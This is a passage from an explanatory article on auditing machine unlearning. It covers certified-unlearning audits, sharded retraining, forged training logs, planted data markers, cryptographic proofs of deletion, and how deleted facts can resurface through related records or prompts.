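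For an image classifier, the lower bounds on ε were too high for ε to limit anything in practice. They were 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set, neither of which comes with a proof, and 142.5 for a method whose proof assumes a convex loss, although this classifier's loss is not convex.

A low result is harder to interpret. Gradient ascent, which did badly on images, had a lower bound of only 0.17 on a model of Shakespeare's text. The version of Koloskova and colleagues' method that limits the weights scored about zero even when its certified ε was 100,000, a value too large to guarantee anything. Either the method removes far more information than its proof guarantees, or the audit missed what was left.

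The gap between zero and 142.5 also exaggerates the difference between the methods. For the certified method, the auditors guessed which three of six large batches the model had unlearned, a choice with only 20 possible answers. By their formula, even correct guesses in all 100 runs would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2. They used large batches because the certified method leaves too little trace of each small batch. Still, the result of zero means that their guesses were not clearly better than chance.

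### Exact deletion by design

Retraining without the forget set needs no proof about noise, but repeating it for every request takes too much computation for a large model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe SISA, a design from Bourtoule and colleagues that takes less computation. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

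With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. This advantage shrinks when requests arrive together. Twenty requests for randomly placed records affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average, which takes 64% of the computation of full retraining. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which tends to make it less accurate, and every answer requires running 20 models. If Anna Weber's address appears in documents in five shards, the developer has to find all five copies.

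To show that it has retrained the model, the developer can keep a log of the weights, the batch of training examples and the settings at each step. A verifier reruns some or all of the steps and checks that each produces the next set of weights in the log. A log that passes shows that the listed data could have produced the model. It does not show that the developer has deleted the forgotten record from its storage.

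### How the same weights can arise without a record

Thudi and colleagues argue that an owner can forge such a log without retraining. At each step, training software computes how much each example in a batch would change the weights, and applies the average. Suppose the four examples in a batch would change one weight by 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the 8 comes from Anna Weber's record. The average is 5. Another batch, without her record, would change that weight by 3, 5, 5 and 7, which also average 5.

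A real model has far too many weights for the averages to match exactly. But the larger the batches, the closer all their averages come to the average for the whole data set, so near matches become easier to find. The owner finds every step that used the record, replaces the batch with one that lacks the record but has nearly the same effect, and leaves the logged weights unchanged. A verifier who reruns these steps finds tiny differences, but verifiers have to tolerate some because computers can round numbers differently each time they repeat a calculation.

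The same weights could now plausibly have come from training with or without the record. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They sampled random batches of 1,000 images and kept the one whose effect was closest to the original batch's. The resulting weights differed from the original weights by a distance of about one millionth.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's weights nor a training log can prove unlearning, and that an audit has to establish which algorithm the owner ran. Its argument also undermines any definition that counts a model as unlearned if training without the record could have produced it, because the original model may already meet that definition, leaving the owner nothing to do.

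The argument is weaker against the definition of certified unlearning, which compares probabilities. Forging shows that training without the record can produce the same weights, but not that it is equally likely to produce them. Thudi and colleagues reply that an owner could make it equally likely by rigging the choice of batches. However, the owner would need the deleted record to imitate its effect, and the reference procedure in the definition has no access to that record. Thudi and colleagues' point about evidence still holds, because no one can tell from a single set of weights how likely it was to arise.

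### How well forging works

One reply is to tolerate no differences. Baluta and colleagues argued that the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce every step exactly, and proved that existing forging methods can't match the steps exactly. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, confirmed that exact reproduction is possible on the original hardware with certain speed optimisations turned off. But they consider it unrealistic to always require this, because a verifier may not have that hardware.

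They therefore measured how large honest differences are in four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. At standard precision, the differences were at most about one millionth. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forged steps were off by at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference, so a verifier would easily notice them.

Replacing a single example in a large batch, as a forger would do after one person's deletion request, was much easier. The errors in these forgeries ranged from only ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest difference. In a low-precision number format that speeds up training, some errors were no larger than honest differences. But the forger has to replace the example every time it was used, including early in training, when the model has not yet learned it and its effect is hard to imitate.

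It is also difficult to set the verifier's threshold for how far a rerun may differ from the log. In one test, rerunning a log on a different graphics processor produced differences of about one millionth. A verifier who had tested only one machine might have expected differences a hundred times smaller, and would then reject an honest log.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, few possible data points can imitate a given record. If t is the permitted difference, the volume of such points shrinks at least as fast as t^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, dividing t by 10 divides the upper bound on the volume by 100,000.

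A forger can search for suitable points instead of drawing them at random, so their rarity does not rule out forging. Dixit and colleagues answer that the forger would have to use unusual data, which a statistical test could detect. This is less convincing for data sets with many near-duplicates, because an ordinary record may be a good substitute for the deleted one.

### Planted markers

People who expect to ask for deletion can mark their data before handing it over. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in which each participant chooses a secret pattern, such as four pixels set to a fixed value, adds it to half of their images, and gives those images the same wrong label. A model trained on them learns to give that label to images that contain the pattern.

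After asking for deletion, the participant sends the model new images with the pattern and accuses the provider if the secret label appears more often than some threshold. Suppose the model has a 95.67% chance of giving the label for each image if it still contains the participant's data, and a 7.75% chance if it doesn't. With 30 images, accusing the provider only if the label appears more than eight times keeps the risk of a false accusation below one in 1,000. The chance of missing a dishonest provider is then about 4 in 10²⁴.

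The table shows Sommer and colleagues' results with 30 queries and the same limit on false accusations. In the last column, the provider used a program that looks for such patterns and trains the model to ignore them.

| Data | p | q | Chance of missing a dishonest provider | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 95.60% | 10.98% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
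| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| News articles | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | Not applicable |

Thirty queries are enough because the participant can measure how well the marker works while the data are still in the model. A tester looking for an unmarked address has no such measurement, so 30 answers that omit the address are much weaker evidence that the model no longer contains it.

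The tiny probabilities account only for chance in the 30 answers. The scheme assumes that participants have enough data to plant a marker, and that the provider can't tell who is asking. A provider that could tell might answer each participant from a model that lacks only that person's data. Later training can overwrite a marker, so participants should check it shortly before they ask for deletion. All these experiments used classifiers. The scheme also can't help people whose data a company has already collected without a marker.

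### Can a dishonest provider pass?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, designed two ways for a provider to cheat. In the first, the provider retrains the model but chooses batches that imitate the deleted data. For example, it can replace each deleted image with the most similar remaining image that has the same label. The log passes with no error because the provider ran every step in it. The marker also disappears, because the provider replaces each marked, falsely labelled image with an ordinary image whose label is correct.

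The second way is to forge a new log from the old one, which is much faster. The table shows F1 scores for CIFAR-10. An F1 score combines two kinds of classification error, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Score on deleted images | Score on new images | Chance that the marker test accepts the deletion | Errors in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 85.3 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | – |
| Honest retraining | 83.6 | 83.1 | 99.8% | None |
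| Retraining on imitations | 82.4 to 83.8 | 81.9 to 83.1 | 99.7% | None |
| Forged log | 100.0 | 85.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Mostly below 0.001 |

Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that providers can pass current checks while keeping the information. The model trained on imitations passed both checks, but it did no better on the deleted images than an honestly retrained model, so there is little sign that it kept anything about them. Its provider also did slightly more work than honest retraining requires. On handwritten digits, however, one version scored 98.2 on the deleted images, compared with 96.4 for honest retraining, which suggests that some influence remained.

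The model with the forged log kept the information, but the marker test detected this. Its log would pass only if the verifier tolerated errors of about 0.001, a thousand times the largest honest difference that Suliman and colleagues measured at standard precision. So neither method clearly kept the deleted data and also passed strict versions of both checks.

The imitation method reveals a weakness in logs. The deleted record influenced which batches the provider chose, even though it appears in none of them. A verifier could prevent this by supplying the random seed that determines the batches.

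### Cryptographic proofs

A company may not want to show a verifier its training data and weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) uses a SNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation.

The company first proves that it obtained its model by running an agreed training procedure on a specific data set. After a deletion request, it proves that it updated the model with an agreed unlearning procedure and that the record to be deleted is not in the new data set. Further proofs cover each later update, so the company can't put the record back undetected. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented this for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks.

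The proof identifies records by number. If the company deletes record 417, which contains Anna Weber's address, and adds the same text back as record 9,002, the proof is still valid. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem out of scope, partly because another person could honestly submit the same data.

The proof also shows only that the company ran the agreed procedure, not that the procedure works. One of the three implemented procedures subtracts the changes that a record made to the weights during training, but it does not undo the effect of those changes on every later training step. Likewise, a valid proof that a company ran gradient ascent would not rule out recovering the information through relearning.

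Retraining avoids this problem, but *ZK-APEX* (2025) says that proofs of full retraining are impractical to generate, and that a company can still obtain a valid proof by choosing batches that imitate the deleted data. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose what they call the first effective strategies against the best forging attacks. Their system marks each record as included or excluded, and can also prove the removal of a feature or a whole class.

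The user also has to know that the company's product runs the model in the proof, because a company could retrain a model, prove that it did, and keep serving the old one. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that existing proofs of unlearning include no way to check which model the product runs.

### Facts that return after a perfect deletion

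Even with ε and δ at zero, an unlearned model may reveal whatever a retrained model would. Suppose a company retrains without Anna Weber's record, proves that it did so, and serves the new model. Her husband's record, with the same surname and address, is still in the training data. If the new model infers her address from his record and gives it in 40% of its answers, the deletion still meets the formal definition.

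Information can also return through the prompt, because language models can use information in a prompt without further training. If someone describes a forgotten concept to the model, it can reason about the concept as if it had never forgotten it. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" and argue that even exact unlearning is not enough to control what a model produces.

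When a model repeats information from its prompt, how much this matters depends on who supplied the information. A user who types in Anna Weber's address learns nothing new when the model repeats it, but does learn something if the product's search tool added the address to the prompt.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter content even after exact unlearning. A proof about training does not show how often such a filter fails, so developers still have to test the outputs.
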